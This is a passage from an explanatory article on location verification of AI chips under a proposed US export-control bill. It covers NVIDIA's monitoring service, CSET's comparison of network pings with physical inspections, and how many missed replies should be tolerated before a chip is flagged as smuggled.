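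The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also fear that the bill would reduce exports. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

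NVIDIA has since moved toward location checks. On November 30, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Smugglers may have taken more than four times that many to China in two years. NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused.

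Three days later NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Fleet Intelligence would help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone. The remaining dispute is therefore more about who runs location checks and what happens when one fails than about whether the checks are possible.

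NVIDIA particularly opposes "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the bill doesn't require them. But without them, a buyer in China can keep using a chip after the verifier detects it. Detection then harms only the smugglers and middlemen whom enforcement can reach, and helps stop later shipments.

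Another objection is that location is the wrong thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. If a Chinese developer rented chips in Singapore over the internet, the chips would pass every location check. Better checks on smuggling would make such rentals more attractive, so the verifier would also need to know who is using the chips.

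### Comparing pings with inspections

CSET's researchers compared five groups of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on nearby networks, and pings. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. Video failed on security because an operator could stage a walkthrough or create one with AI, a problem Avellar also raises.

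They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what physical inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections didn't find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, as Feldgoise told Tavenner.

This is plausible whether checks are frequent or rare. Once the landmarks are running, another ping costs almost nothing and can reach every connected chip, while every inspection requires staff and travel. More frequent pings would also find few extra chips, because a chip that has been moved permanently will usually fail the first ping after the move.

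The result holds across many scenarios, but they could all rest on wrong assumptions. Nobody knows how many smugglers could defeat a ping. If the most capable ones could, expensive inspections might find the only chips that matter, even though pings found more chips per dollar. CSET therefore recommends using inspections to follow up leads from pings.

The researchers are also cautious about the value of the whole system. CSET calls its cost "feasible but non-trivial", whereas IAPS had estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra trouble could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. The report says that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Pings can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using a chip,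 and well-resourced adversaries might fake a chip's location.

CSET recommends that BIS let companies try different methods first and perhaps require one later. It also recommends having an independent organization run the landmarks and making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. If every reseller were responsible only for its own stock, a chip could disappear between two of them without either having to report it.

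### Why silence matters more than timing

The timing of checks mainly affects how soon the verifier finds a smuggled chip. If the chip would be useful for three years, finding it a week late gives the buyer less than 1% of that time. The check dates don't need to be secret, as long as the checks are too frequent for anyone to bring the chip back for each one.

A smuggled chip can't reply quickly to a landmark near its approved location unless someone has defeated the system. The smuggler's simplest option is to disconnect the chip. If nothing happens when a chip stops answering, smugglers can ignore the checks, however frequent they are.

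Slow replies are the easier problem because the verifier can repeat the ping and keep only the fastest reply. One fast reply is enough to clear the chip, since a chip in the wrong country will never produce one. If the fastest reply gets slower and stays slower, the verifier should find out why, though IAPS notes that the data center may just have changed its internet connection.

Some chips will never respond to a location check. Avellar points out that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a reseller could divert them. The verifier therefore needs to set a deadline for each chip's first response, counted from when it leaves the factory, and require an explanation for any chip still in its box.

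Newsroom America describes the bill's toughest option as a GPU that signals its location when it comes online. In principle, these signals could be frequent enough, because nobody can move a data-center chip without switching it off. But a smuggler could keep the chip off the internet after moving it, so the verifier would still need to request replies at regular intervals and notice when they stop.

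### How many missed replies to allow

Suppose 100,000 chips should each reply once a day, and 1% of replies go missing for innocent reasons. Flagging every missed reply would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If misses are independent, the chance that a compliant chip misses two in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so flagging only after two consecutive misses would produce ten false alarms a day. Each additional miss required before flagging divides that number by 100.

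| Misses in a row before a flag | False alarms | Time to flag a silent chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 a day | 1 day |
| 2 | 10 a day | 2 days |
| 3 | About 36 a year | 3 days |
| 4 | About one every 3 years | 4 days |

Waiting for the third miss delays detection by only a day and makes each flag far more likely to be real. If smugglers divert 100 of these chips a year and disconnect them, the two-miss rule produces about 3,650 false alarms and 100 correct flags, so fewer than 3% of flags are real. The three-miss rule produces about 136 flags, of which about 73% are real. BIS could plausibly investigate 136 flags a year, but probably not the 3,750 that the two-miss rule would produce.

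Misses are rarely independent, because a chip that is broken today will probably still be broken tomorrow. Suppose that, as in the heartbeat example, about 91 of the 100,000 chips go offline for repair each day, and each stays offline for 11 days. About 1% of chips are then offline at any moment, as before, but every chip that goes offline misses at least three replies in a row. The three-miss rule would therefore produce about 33,000 false alarms a year instead of 36.

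The verifier could avoid all of these false alarms by waiting 14 days before flagging a chip. A smuggler would gain less than two extra weeks with a chip that lasts for years. A verifier looking for a short training run couldn't wait that long.

Shared outages cause false alarms in bursts. If a data center with 5,000 chips loses its connection for three days, the three-miss rule flags all 5,000 at once. Independent misses would take 137 years to produce that many false alarms. If a landmark fails, every chip that depends on it will seem to be missing. The verifier should group such flags into one incident and first check whether the fault is its own. Having more than one landmark within range of each site would help with landmark failures.

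But if the verifier excuses every check missed during an outage, an operator could disconnect the site, ship out 50 chips and blame the network. Every chip should therefore have to respond within a day or so of the connection returning. If only 4,950 of 5,000 chips responded, the verifier would know that 50 were unaccounted for. There should also be a limit on how long a whole site can go without responding before an inspector visits. The "reasonable time" in the bill could serve as that limit if the Commerce Department sets it in days and doesn't let operators restart it with each new excuse.

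A smuggler could still claim that missing chips are broken. The verifier could look for this by comparing the share of chips that each operator reports as broken. An operator with 2,000 chips should have about 20 offline for repair, so if it has sold 100 others to China, it will report six times the normal rate. Smugglers who spread the missing chips over many operators would be harder to spot this way, so the verifier could also ask to see a random sample of the missing chips. If 1,000 of them are really broken and 100 are in China, asking to see 32 gives a 95% chance of picking at least one that the operator can't produce. The operator shouldn't learn which chips the verifier has picked until the inspector is ready to see them.
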